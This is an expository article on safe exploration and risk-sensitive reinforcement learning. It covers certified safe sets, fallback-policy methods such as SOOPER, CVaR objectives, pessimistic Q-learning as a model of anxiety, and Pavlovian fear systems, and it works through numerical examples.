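A limit on expected cost lets an agent try a doubtful option in a few episodes. That gives little protection to a Mars rover if one steep slope could tip it over for good, so the rover needs to know that a place is safe before it goes there. It can start from places its designers know are safe and move outward, entering a new place only once it can use its data to certify that the place is safe. The certified places form its *safe set*, which grows as the rover learns.

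Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an exploring agent should only visit states from which it can very probably return. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, introduced a safe set that grows outward. It puts error bars around its safety estimates and tests only settings that are safe with high probability. But SafeOpt is a bandit algorithm (Murali, Deka and Baumann, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, 2026), so it can jump to any setting it has certified. An agent in an environment with states has to travel between them, so in 2016 Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the two ideas, requiring a safe path to each new state and a safe path back.

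### One cycle of expansion

CoLSAFE-MDP, the algorithm that Murali and colleagues propose, works on a grid. The agent knows where each move leads, but not how safe or rewarding the cells are. Each cell $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, and the agent must stay in cells where this value is at least $h$. It repeats five steps:

1. From noisy measurements, it estimates the safety value of each cell and puts an error bar around the estimate. The lower end of the bar is $l(s)$.
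2. It certifies a cell $s$ if the safe set contains some cell $s'$ for which
$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h$$
where $L$ is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.
3. It drops any newly certified cell that it can't step into from the safe set, or from which it can't get back through certified cells.
4. It looks for cells in the safe set that border on cells which might be safe but aren't certified. It travels to the one with the widest error bar, staying inside the safe set.
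5. It adds the new measurements to its data.

Once every error bar in the safe set is narrow enough, the agent stops expanding the set and collects reward inside it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never enters an unsafe cell if the starting cells are safe and $L$ is large enough. The $\delta$ allows for misleading measurements, not for risks the agent takes on purpose.

The third step keeps the agent out of places that are safe but have no exit, such as the bottom of a pit with smooth walls. This check is harder when moves have random outcomes, since a rover on sand, for example, may skid past the cell it was aiming for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies three tests to each new state: the state must be safe, the agent must have a guaranteed way back from it, and the agent must be able to reach it without risk of landing in a state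 that fails the first two tests.

### A row of ten cells

Suppose a rover starts in cell 1 of a row of ten. A cell is safe if its value is at least 0. Neighbouring values differ by at most 1, and the rover measures the value of its own cell exactly.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
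| Reward per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first measurement certifies cells 2 and 3, whose values must be at least 1.5 and 0.5. A measurement in cell 2 then certifies cell 4. The rover measures 0.5 in cell 4, so the value of cell 5 could be anything from $-0.5$ to 1.5. The rover can't enter cell 5, so the safe set stops growing.

More data will not change this, because a measurement on the left that certified a cell beyond the dip would also certify every cell in between, since those cells are closer to the measurement. Cells 5 and 6 lie in between and are unsafe, so no correct measurement can certify them. The rover therefore collects 0.1 per step forever, and over a million steps it earns about 900,000 less than it would in cell 10.

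This rover has had no early loss and has no low estimate of cell 10, so its avoidance of the cell isn't the hot stove effect. It wouldn't go to cell 10 even if it estimated the reward there at 1.

The rover is right that the dip in this example is unsafe, but it would still stop in cell 4 if cells 5 and 6 each had a value of 0.3, which would make the whole row safe. Since $0.5 - 1$ is below zero, it would never find out that it could have crossed. Uncertain measurements stop it even earlier. If the lower end of each error bar is 0.6 below the true value, cell 3 has a lower bound of 0.9, which isn't enough to certify cell 4. In CoLSAFE-MDP, which averages measurements over nearby cells, the margin of error never drops below $L$ times the averaging radius, however much data the agent collects.

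With a smaller $L$, the rover can certify more cells from each measurement, but those cells are only guaranteed to be safe if $L$ is valid. If the designers set $L$ to 0.4 in the original row, the first measurement would certify every cell up to cell 7, including the two unsafe ones.

### What "near-optimal" means in the theorems

Murali and colleagues prove that their agent ends up with a near-optimal policy. They compare it with "the true optimal policy restricted to the safe space", which they narrow in the proof to states that are both safe and reachable. In the row, that means the best policy that stays in cells 1 to 4, so a rover that earns 0.1 per step forever counts as optimal.

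The guarantee also allows a shortfall of up to $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar\beta$ is the margin of error at which exploration stops. With the settings used in the experiments, $\bar\beta$ must be above 0.08 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the allowed shortfall is more than 16. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

Other recent theorems have the same restriction. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) write that "we cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies", because finding them would require running policies that might be unsafe. Their agent earns nearly as much reward as the best policy in the connected set. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise guarantee "near-optimality over the reachable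 component".

In both papers, the gaps separate policies rather than places. A policy is reachable if the agent could turn a known safe policy into it through a continuous series of small changes, with every intermediate policy also safe. Suppose a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right and end at the same spot. If the agent starts with a policy that steers left and gradually changes it to steer right, some policy in between drives into the obstacle. The policy that steers right is therefore in a separate component of the safe set, and the agent cannot reach it even if that route is much faster.

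The agent may still find that route. The theorem guarantees a policy at least as good as the best one in the connected component, and Vignola and colleagues' algorithm can choose any policy that its models certify. If the car handles the same way on both sides, data from left-hand trips may be enough to certify a right-hand one. The rover cannot safely reach cell 10, because its only route there runs through the unsafe cells.

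The agent's safety margin can also determine whether two regions are connected. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1, and the policies linking two regions have costs of up to 0.9. An agent that stays 0.2 below the limit has to treat some of these policies as unsafe, which separates the regions, while a margin of 0.05 leaves them connected. But a smaller margin takes more learning. In the bound Vignola and colleagues prove, halving the permitted error in the learned model at least quadruples the number of episodes.

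### SOOPER: a safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a set of safe states. Its algorithm, SOOPER, works on constrained MDPs with a budget $d$ for the expected cost of each episode. The baseline is a cautious *prior policy*, which designers might train in a simulator or on recorded data, and the agent then learns a better policy.

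While it acts, the agent adds up the discounted cost of the episode so far, $c_{<t}$. It also has a learned model of the environment, which it uses to calculate $Q_c(s_t, a_t)$, a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ now and following the prior policy from then on. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The agent takes the new policy's action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

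Otherwise it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. The agent has used 0.3 and estimates that taking the next action and then following the prior would cost 0.6, including the penalty. The total is 0.9, so it takes the action, which costs 0.1 and brings the amount used to 0.4. The estimate for the following action is 0.7, which would bring the total to 1.1, so the agent switches to the prior. It switches in time because the earlier total of 0.9 already included the cost of falling back after the first action.

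The agent trains its new policy in episodes simulated by the learned model, where accidents do no harm. Each episode ends when the agent would have switched to the prior, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. If the prior would have earned 40 and some safe route earns 60, training favours that route. This setup lets the agent use ordinary reinforcement learning without handling the constraint separately. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Data from those places reduce the penalty in $Q_c$, so the agent can follow the new policy for longer before switching.

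Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the cumulative regret over $N$ episodes:

$$R(N) \le O\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the maximal information gain, which measures how much the data could still reveal about the environment. It grows slowly with $N$ if the environment behaves smoothly. Regret is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Two earlier algorithms for continuous problems, SAILR and ActSafe, have guarantees only for the final policy, so the agent could do very badly during training.

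The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the reward lost because uncertainty would make the agent fall back even under the best policy. The second is the gap between the learned policy and the best one for the simulated problem. Both shrink as the model improves.

The constants in the bound can be enormous. One depends on how randomly the prior policy acts. For a single control that ranges from $-1$ to 1, it includes the factor $e^{2/\sigma_a^2}$, where $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the prior's actions. This factor is about 7 for a spread of 1 and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a spread of 0.2. The theorem therefore gives little information about how many episodes the agent needs if the prior is nearly deterministic.

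### Where SOOPER's closed regions come from

SOOPER's regret theorem compares the agent with the best policy that meets the cost limit, without reference to reachable regions. The restriction is in the assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a cost budget of 1. In the area behind a gate, the best policy earns a lot at no cost, but the prior policy would steer the robot back past fragile shelves at an expected cost of 1.5. Because this exceeds the budget, the robot has to switch to the prior policy before it goes through the gate, even if it knows the warehouse perfectly. It could enter the area if the prior policy parked it there instead.

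Wendl and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that without the assumption, SOOPER converges to the best policy that is "safely reachable" given the prior. The agent can learn to do much better than its prior policy, but it can go only where that policy could take over at an acceptable cost.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking and driving. For each task, they trained the prior policy under one set of physical conditions and then changed them. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it matched or beat every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when random disturbances of up to 0.25 were added to controls that ranged from $-1$ to 1.

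They then tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. After training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit in the five repetitions. When they repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, SOOPER again improved on the prior policy without exceeding the cost limit.

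These are averages, so they don't rule out individual collisions. How much hitting a tyre counted depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted more than a gentle touch.

Further tests suggest that the prior policy helps agents learn as well as preventing accidents. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal to make it harder to find. Agents that learned their new policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. SOOPER also ends simulated episodes early. When the researchers let them continue, costs stayed high on two tasks, because nothing in training discouraged actions that would trigger the fallback.

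### Many sampled models, or one cheap map

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, has no fallback policy. It draws a set of possible models of the environment and looks for a policy whose expected cost is below the limit in all of them, with some margin. If at least one model is close to the real environment, the policy is safe there too.

The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If each dimension adds 2.5 to the exponent in the formula, and the accepted risk of having no good model is 5%, the proof requires about 66,000 models for four dimensions and 1.5 billion for eight. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit and came close to the best performance, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both. On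 a race car, SBSRL again improved safely on its starting policy, and the average-model version had higher costs.

SBSRL also explores differently from SOOPER. It requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than giving a bonus for it. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. Exploration ends when no certified policy meets the minimum, and the agent may still know almost nothing about the regions outside its safe set.

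CoLSAFE-MDP's main advantage is speed. Earlier algorithms of this type estimate safety with Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP uses local averages, which it can update in constant time. Murali and colleagues compared it with one of the earlier algorithms on a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe cell, while the older algorithm took 10.73 seconds and entered one. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policies earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the older algorithm's.

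Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 cells as safe, nearly three times the older algorithm's 674. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a correct count. The older algorithm also had a rule for stopping its expansion early, so it would probably have certified fewer cells anyway.

The algorithms also use different definitions of safety. CoLSAFE-MDP requires every state the agent visits to be safe, but it starts with a model of where each move leads. SOOPER and SBSRL have to learn that model, and they limit only the expected cost of an episode. They don't need to check that the agent can return, because each episode starts afresh. Prajapat and colleagues use no resets. Their agent learns how its actions work during one continuous run, satisfies its constraints at every step, and always has a plan for returning to a known safe region, though it doesn't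 have to return before exploring further.

### Opening a closed region

How to open a region depends on what keeps the agent out. If the rover stops at a dip that only looks unsafe, better information is enough. In the version of the row where cells 5 and 6 have a value of 0.3, the rover could certify cells 5, 6 and 7 in turn if the designers knew that safety changes by at most 0.2 per cell in that stretch. Murali and colleagues suggest using such local limits in future work. A good simulator could help in the same way if the designers know how far it may differ from reality.

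If the dip really is unsafe, information alone won't get the rover across. Even if it knew that cell 8 was safe, it would still have to drive through cells 5 and 6 to get there. The designers could build a detour, or they could land a second rover in cell 8 to certify cells 7, 9 and 10 from that side.

Gaps between policies are easier to close. Vignola and colleagues count a region as reachable if prior knowledge certifies at least one policy in it. If the agent knows only how to pass the obstacle on the left, a demonstration of a safe pass on the right, perhaps from a mentor or a recording, could be enough to make that region reachable. With SOOPER, the designers can also replace the fallback, as in the example of the robot that parks.

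The remaining option is to accept some risk. An agent can't cross the dip if every state must be safe, but it may be able to if the rule only limits expected cost. If crossing has an expected cost of 0.4 and the budget is 1, SOOPER can cross, provided that falling back at any point along the way wouldn't use up the rest of the budget.

Whether the rover should cross depends on how bad a wreck would be and how many steps remain. Suppose each of the two unsafe cells has a 5% chance of wrecking it. The rover then has about a 90% chance of getting through both, after which it earns 1 per step instead of 0.1. If only reward matters, it should cross. If a wreck also carries a penalty of a million, crossing is worthwhile only when more than about 121,500 steps remain. The rover can't work this out from its own measurements because it has no data on the unsafe cells or the reward in cell 10, so someone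 has to give it those figures or make the decision for it.

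## Caution built into the objective

A rover that knew the reward in cell 10 and the chance of a wreck might still refuse to cross if it cared more about its worst outcomes than about its average reward. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.95 and $-10$ with probability 0.05. It pays 0.45 on average, so an agent that maximises average reward should prefer it to a certain 0. But half of the worst tenth of outcomes are losses of 10 and the other half are gains of 1, so that tenth averages $-4.5$. An agent that maximises this figure refuses the option even when it knows the payoffs and probabilities exactly, so more observations would not change its choice.

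The mean of the worst outcomes is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Mahajan and Seymour define it for a return $G$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\zeta(G) = E\left[G \mid G \le v_\zeta(G)\right]$$

where $v_\zeta(G)$ is the value that marks off the worst share $\zeta$ of returns. (If many outcomes are tied at that value, as the gains of 1 are here, only enough of them count to fill the share.) With $\zeta = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\zeta$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. The agent accepts the option above only if $\zeta$ is greater than 0.55.

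With $\zeta = 0.1$, the agent in effect treats a rare loss as ten times as likely as it is. It accepts this option only if the chance of losing 10 is below 1 in 110, whereas an agent that maximises average reward would accept it at any chance below 1 in 11. The true chance is 1 in 20, so the cautious agent refuses the option and forgoes an average of 0.45 per round forever, although its regret is zero by its own measure.

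An older approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. Suppose a second option pays 10.9 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses 0.1. It has the same mean and variance as the first, so an agent using this approach values the two equally, even though the second can never lose more than 0.1. CVaR at $\zeta = 0.1$ is $-0.1$ for the second option and $-4.5$ for the first.

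### Setting the risk level once or at every step

An agent that makes repeated choices can apply its risk level in two ways. *Precommitted CVaR* fixes the level at the start and applies it to the run's total reward. *Nested CVaR* applies the same level again at every step.

Suppose the agent may take the first option up to 200 times, with $\zeta = 0.1$. Under nested CVaR, each try counts as $-4.5$, so the agent refuses all of them. Under precommitted CVaR, it compares whole runs, in which gains and losses largely average out. If it takes the option every time, the worst tenth of runs average a total reward of about 27, which is better than refusing. By this measure, taking the option every time breaks even with refusing at about 100 tries.

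Precommitting also makes the agent's caution depend on its luck. Suppose it has to take the option once and can then choose whether to take it again. If the first try loses, the run is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so the agent maximises average reward and takes the option again. If the first try wins, the agent considers only the worst 5.3% of what may follow and is more cautious than before. A nested agent considers the worst 10% in both cases.

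Mahajan and Seymour describe early work on the balloon task, a laboratory game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money and a burst loses the money earned so far. In that work, precommitted CVaR led to more caution than nested CVaR on a single balloon, at the same nominal risk level. This may be because every pump that doesn't burst the balloon is good luck, and a precommitted agent grows more cautious after good luck.

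### Why caution takes more experience

A cautious objective gives most weight to the events the agent sees least often. Suppose an option has never produced its loss of 10. An agent that maximises average reward needs 32 tries without a loss to be 95% sure that the chance of one is below the agent's limit of 1 in 11. The agent with $\zeta = 0.1$ has a limit of 1 in 110, and needs 329 tries without a loss to be equally sure that the chance is below it.

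The increase can be far steeper with other measures of risk. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that maximise

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta} \log E\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward from an episode of $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. When $\beta$ is small, $V$ is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

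With $\beta = -1$ and ten-step episodes, an option might earn 10 in almost every episode but nothing in one out of 22,000. That risk lowers the mean by less than 0.0005 but lowers $V$ from 10 to 9.3. To choose well between two such options, the agent has to estimate the frequency of an event it may not see in 22,000 episodes.

Fei and colleagues use a pair of options like this to prove a lower bound. For every learning algorithm there are problems in which the expected regret after $T$ steps, measured in $V$, is at least of order

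$$\frac{e^{|\beta| H/2} - 1}{|\beta|}\,\sqrt{T \log T}$$

provided that the episodes are long enough and there are enough of them. With episodes of 20 steps, the fraction is 10 for an agent that is almost indifferent to risk and 295 for one with $|\beta| = 0.5$. Average regret falls roughly with the square root of time, so an algorithm that matched the bound would need about 870 times as many steps to bring the second agent's average regret down to the same level.

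The algorithms in the 2020 paper have much larger regret bounds than this. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removed an extra factor of about $e^{|\beta|H^2}$ through a smaller exploration bonus and a better analysis. For 20 steps and $|\beta| = 0.1$, that factor is $2 \times 10^{17}$. The improved bound still grows exponentially, and the lower bound implies that no algorithm can avoid this. These results concern this measure of risk and don't carry over directly to CVaR.

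A risk-averse objective doesn't make the learning itself cautious. The algorithms of Fei and colleagues start with optimistic values and add a bonus for unfamiliar actions, as UCB does. A more risk-averse agent needs a larger bonus, so it may take many losses while learning which policy best avoids them.

### How fear spreads from the danger

An agent may also avoid harmless places because it expects to choose badly once it gets there. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state by its best action. *Pessimistic Q-learning* mixes the best action with the worst:

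$$Q_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[w \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') + (1-w) \min_{a'} Q_w(s',a')\right]$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary rule, and with $w = 0$ the agent expects to take the worst action at every later step. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) used the rule to model anxiety in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*. Their agent takes the action with the highest value at every step, but it wrongly expects to do otherwise at later steps.

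Suppose a corridor ends in a danger with a reward of $-10$. At each position the agent can leave, for a reward of 0, or walk one step closer. Without discounting, an agent with $w = 1$ values every position at 0, since it will leave before reaching the danger. An agent with $w = 0.5$ values the position next to the danger at $-5$, the one before it at $-2.5$ and the one before that at $-1.25$. If a reward of 1 lies three steps from the danger, this agent gives it up because $1 - 1.25$ is negative, although it could collect the reward and leave without risk.

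Zorowitz and colleagues simulated the same effect on an open grid with one reward of 10 and one punishment of $-10$. With $w = 1$, even the squares next to the punishment had positive values. With lower $w$, negative values spread outward and the agent took wider detours. In another simulation, negative values spread so far during learning that the agent stopped moving, which the researchers compare to the way anxiety can lead to depression.

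More data about the world doesn't help, as the fork between Left and Right shows. Suppose two doors lie behind the loss of 0.5, one leading to the reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Right is then worth $-0.5 + 0.9w$, and the agent goes left if $w$ is below two thirds. An agent that was only unsure whether the reward existed could find out in a single visit, but the pessimistic agent could choose the correct door a hundred times and still go left, because nothing in the model changes $w$.

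The model reproduces several findings about anxious people, such as their tendency to stop pumping the balloon earlier. The most specific evidence comes from an experiment by Fung and colleagues, in which people collected points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. This fits the model because a fast predator attacks at once, so there is no later decision to get wrong. These findings don't directly show that anxious people distrust their own later choices.

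Pessimism could also explain why volunteers in the study by Huys and colleagues avoided sequences with a large loss. They may have expected to choose badly afterwards and fail to win the money back. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest testing this by changing only the moves that follow the loss. People who stop evaluating at the loss would ignore the change, while pessimists should accept the loss more often as the later moves improve.

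Correcting the belief may not end the avoidance immediately. The agent has stored low values for many places and has to relearn them step by step. If it learns only from its own visits, it will be slow to correct the values of places it avoids.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

Caution can also come from the learning rule. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) makes an agent sensitive to risk by transforming its prediction errors instead of its returns. In the simplest version, the learning rate is $\eta^+$ when an outcome is better than expected and $\eta^-$ when it is worse.

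Take the option that pays 1 or $-10$ again, and let $\kappa$ be $\eta^-/\eta^+$. The estimate $Q$ stops drifting when the upward and downward changes balance, so that $0.95(1-Q) = 0.05\,\kappa\,(Q+10)$. This gives

$$Q = \frac{0.95 - 0.5\kappa}{0.95 + 0.05\kappa}$$

The estimate settles around the true mean of 0.45 with equal rates, around zero when $\kappa$ is 1.9, and around $-0.5$ when $\kappa$ is 3. Continued sampling removes the bias in the hot stove effect, but here, with $\kappa$ at 3, the estimate would stay near $-0.5$ even if the agent had to take the option on every trial.

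Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, scanned people's brains while they learned the values of stimuli whose payoffs had the same average but varied by different amounts. Mahajan and Seymour recount that a model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted the choices better than either an ordinary learning model or one in which subjective value was not proportional to payoff. More risk-averse people had relatively higher learning rates for bad surprises. Prediction-error signals in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, also matched the values people had learned.

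Reduced sampling would also make people less likely to choose the variable stimuli. But ordinary learning from one's own choices already includes that effect, so reduced sampling can't easily explain why the model with two learning rates fitted better.

### Brave and timid mice

Fear of a new object can come from a belief that it is dangerous, from aversion to risk, or from both. Shen and Dayan tried to separate the two causes in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (2025), using data on 26 mice from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues. The mice knew the arena, but a new object stood near one corner. It was harmless and offered no reward.

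All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their noses towards the object and their tails behind them. Twelve brave mice later switched to confident visits with their tails exposed, and these visits became less frequent over time. Five intermediate mice made the same switch but kept up their visits. The nine timid mice never switched during the experiment, though they still came back for short, cautious visits.

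In the model, a mouse imagines that a predator may notice it. The chance of this during a visit of $\tau$ steps is

$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\tau} (1 - \theta_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the extra risk from step $j$. After a safe visit, the mouse lowers its estimate of the risk for every step it stayed, which makes longer visits look safer too. Confident visits satisfy its curiosity faster but leave it more likely to die if a predator notices it. Its curiosity runs down at the object and slowly recovers. The mouse weighs all this by nested CVaR, with a risk level of its own.

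How fast a mouse revises its beliefs matters as much as where they start. Suppose two mice both put the risk of the second step at 28%, the average Shen and Dayan estimated for timid mice. If one mouse holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on two earlier visits, ten safe visits lower its estimate to about 5%. If the other holds it as firmly as if it were based on fifty, the same ten visits lower its estimate only to 23%.

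In the fitted model, timid mice had more rigid beliefs, higher estimates of the risk of long visits, and more risk aversion. Their curiosity ran out before their beliefs had changed much, and their later visits were too rare and short for them to learn that staying longer was safe. The result resembles the hot stove effect, except that nothing bad ever happened to these mice.

Shen and Dayan could not tell how much of the mice's timidity came from risk aversion. They could fit the behaviour equally well with a model in which every mouse maximised its average return and only beliefs differed. A model in which the mice shared beliefs and differed only in risk aversion couldn't reproduce the full range of behaviour. The mice therefore seem to have differed in their beliefs, and may also have differed in risk aversion.

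Nine other mice already knew the object but met it in a new setting. Eight of them behaved like brave mice, and the model estimated that they were less risk-averse than the brave mice facing a new object. If risk aversion is a stable trait, knowing one object shouldn't change it, so this estimate may also reflect a difference in belief rather than in risk aversion.

In the model, even the timid mice would also eventually make confident visits, though possibly after a very long time. With a risk level of 0.1, a mouse treats a bad next step as at most ten times as likely as it believes, so the exaggerated risk also goes to zero as safe visits bring the believed risk towards zero. This kind of aversion can therefore fade when the danger is imaginary, but the 1 in 20 chance of losing 10 is real, and more data will only confirm it.

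### Preference or mistaken belief

A single refusal can't show whether an agent is risk-averse or overestimates the risk. An agent with $\zeta = 0.1$ that correctly estimates a 5% chance of losing 10 values the option at $-4.5$. An agent that maximises average reward but wrongly estimates that chance at 50% gives the option the same value.

If both agents had to take the option 1,000 times, each would see about 50 losses. The second should then lower its estimate and accept the option, while the first should keep refusing. Shen and Dayan note that risk aversion still affects behaviour once learning is complete, and suggest that a well-chosen series of environments might reveal it. In their model, forced exposure would also make a timid mouse switch to confident visits sooner.

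A rigid belief can still look like a preference in this test. If the second agent's belief carried the weight of 1,000 earlier tries, the agent would still expect a loss 27.5% of the time after 1,000 real tries, and would refuse. With people, an experimenter can ask how often they expect to lose. Those with a mistaken belief should give too high a figure, while those who only dislike the risk should be roughly right.

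Unequal learning rates need a different test, because forced experience does not correct the low estimate. The experimenter can tell people the payoffs and probabilities of a new option, so they don't have to learn them by trial and error. People whose caution comes only from how they update their estimates should accept a good option when they can calculate its value, while people with a cautious objective should still refuse it. A separate fear system could complicate either result by making people withdraw regardless of what they have calculated.

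If someone distrusts their own later choices, the experimenter can remove those choices. In the corridor, an automatic exit after the reward of 1 would make that reward worth collecting even for the pessimistic agent. Zorowitz and colleagues propose a related test. People usually prefer an option that lets them choose again later, even when the extra choice gains them nothing. The model predicts that this preference will be weaker in anxious people.

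Zorowitz and colleagues point out that the belief could also be about the world. Someone who trusts their own choices but expects the world to be unpredictable or hostile would avoid much the same places. The distinction matters for treatment because practice at making good decisions might help a person who doubts their own choices, but it would not address the fear that good choices won't work.

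## A separate memory for punishment

An agent that stores a single value for each action keeps no separate record of harm. Once the Q-learning agent at the fork has learned about the reward that follows the loss, it values Right at 0.4, the same as an action that gave a reward of 0.4 with no loss. If the final reward rose from 1 to 2, its estimate for Right would rise to 1.3, although each trip would still begin with a loss of 0.5.

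A second value that counts only punishments would be 0.5 for Right, whatever the reward, and zero for the painless action. The agent could then give harm more or less weight as its circumstances changed, without relearning the maze. Animals seem to adjust the weight of pain this way. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger or thirst suppressed the lasting pain of an injury.

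Mahajan and colleagues gave their simulated agent a second value of this kind. Its *instrumental system* is an ordinary Q-learner that learns which actions bring the best return. Its *Pavlovian system* learns which states predict harm and triggers a fixed response, in this case withdrawal.

### How fear enters the choice

The Pavlovian system ignores rewards. It takes only the punishment $p$ from the signal $R$ that the agent receives:

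$$p = -\min(R, 0)$$

A loss of 0.5 gives a $p$ of 0.5, and any reward gives a $p$ of zero. The system then learns a fear value for each state:

$$V_p(s) \leftarrow V_p(s) + \eta\left[p + \gamma V_p(s') - V_p(s)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The update resembles Q-learning but has no maximum over actions, so $V_p(s)$ estimates the pain that follows state $s$ given how the agent actually behaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fear value of the fork is 0.05 after one trip to the right and 0.33 after ten in a row, and it approaches 0.5 if the agent keeps going right.

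To choose an action, the agent combines the two systems into a score:

$$\rho(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal} \\ (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions by softmax over these scores instead of the action values alone, so at $\omega = 0$ it is an ordinary Q-learner.

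Suppose that going left counts as a withdrawal at the fork, that the action values are correct (0.1 for Left and 0.4 for Right), and that the fear value has reached 0.5. Left then has the higher score whenever $\omega$ is above 0.375. At $\omega = 0.5$, the scores are 0.3 for Left and 0.2 for Right, so the agent tends to go left even though it correctly values Right more. This in effect counts the pain twice, because $Q$ already includes it.

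The agent also has to know which moves are withdrawals. Mahajan and colleagues found these moves in their simulations by first training an agent in the same maze with punishments only. One reviewer of their paper objected that such training would itself be very dangerous. The researchers replied that it stands in for evolution, and that an agent that learned its withdrawal moves along the way had similar results.

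### A weight that rises with surprise

A constant $\omega$ makes the agent equally fearful on its first day and its thousandth. Mahajan and colleagues therefore also tried a flexible weight, which depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The agent keeps a running average $\Omega$ of the size of its prediction errors:

$$\Omega \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_\Omega \eta)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega \eta\,|\delta|$$

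$$\omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

Psychologists call this average Pearce-Hall associability. The constant $\alpha_\Omega$ sets how quickly the average changes, and $\kappa$ converts the average into a weight. In the main simulation, $\alpha_\Omega$ was 0.6, $\kappa$ was 6.5 and the learning rate was 0.1. With these settings, the weight halves in about 11 steps if nothing surprising happens.

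The average does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. If $\Omega$ starts at zero, an unexpected pain of 0.1 raises $\omega$ to 0.039, while an unexpected reward of 1 raises it to 0.39. The first encounter with the goal therefore adds ten times as much caution as the first painful state. The weight also starts at zero in the simulations, so the agent becomes cautious only after its first surprises.

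The average also does not separate a lack of knowledge from randomness. In the mazes, one move in ten randomly went the wrong way, and learning could not prevent these errors. In the main simulation, the weight therefore settled at 0.42 instead of zero, and the agent remained somewhat fearful even after it had learned the maze as well as it could.

### Fear in simulated mazes

In the first maze, a goal worth 1 lay in the corner opposite the start, and each painful state gave $-0.1$. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent ten times for 1,000 episodes and added up its pain and its steps. Compared with an ordinary Q-learner, fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.5 reduced the pain but increased the number of steps. The agent with a weight of 0.9 did badly on both measures, because it had trouble finding the goal and each episode continued until it did. The agent with the flexible weight suffered almost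 as little pain as the one with a weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

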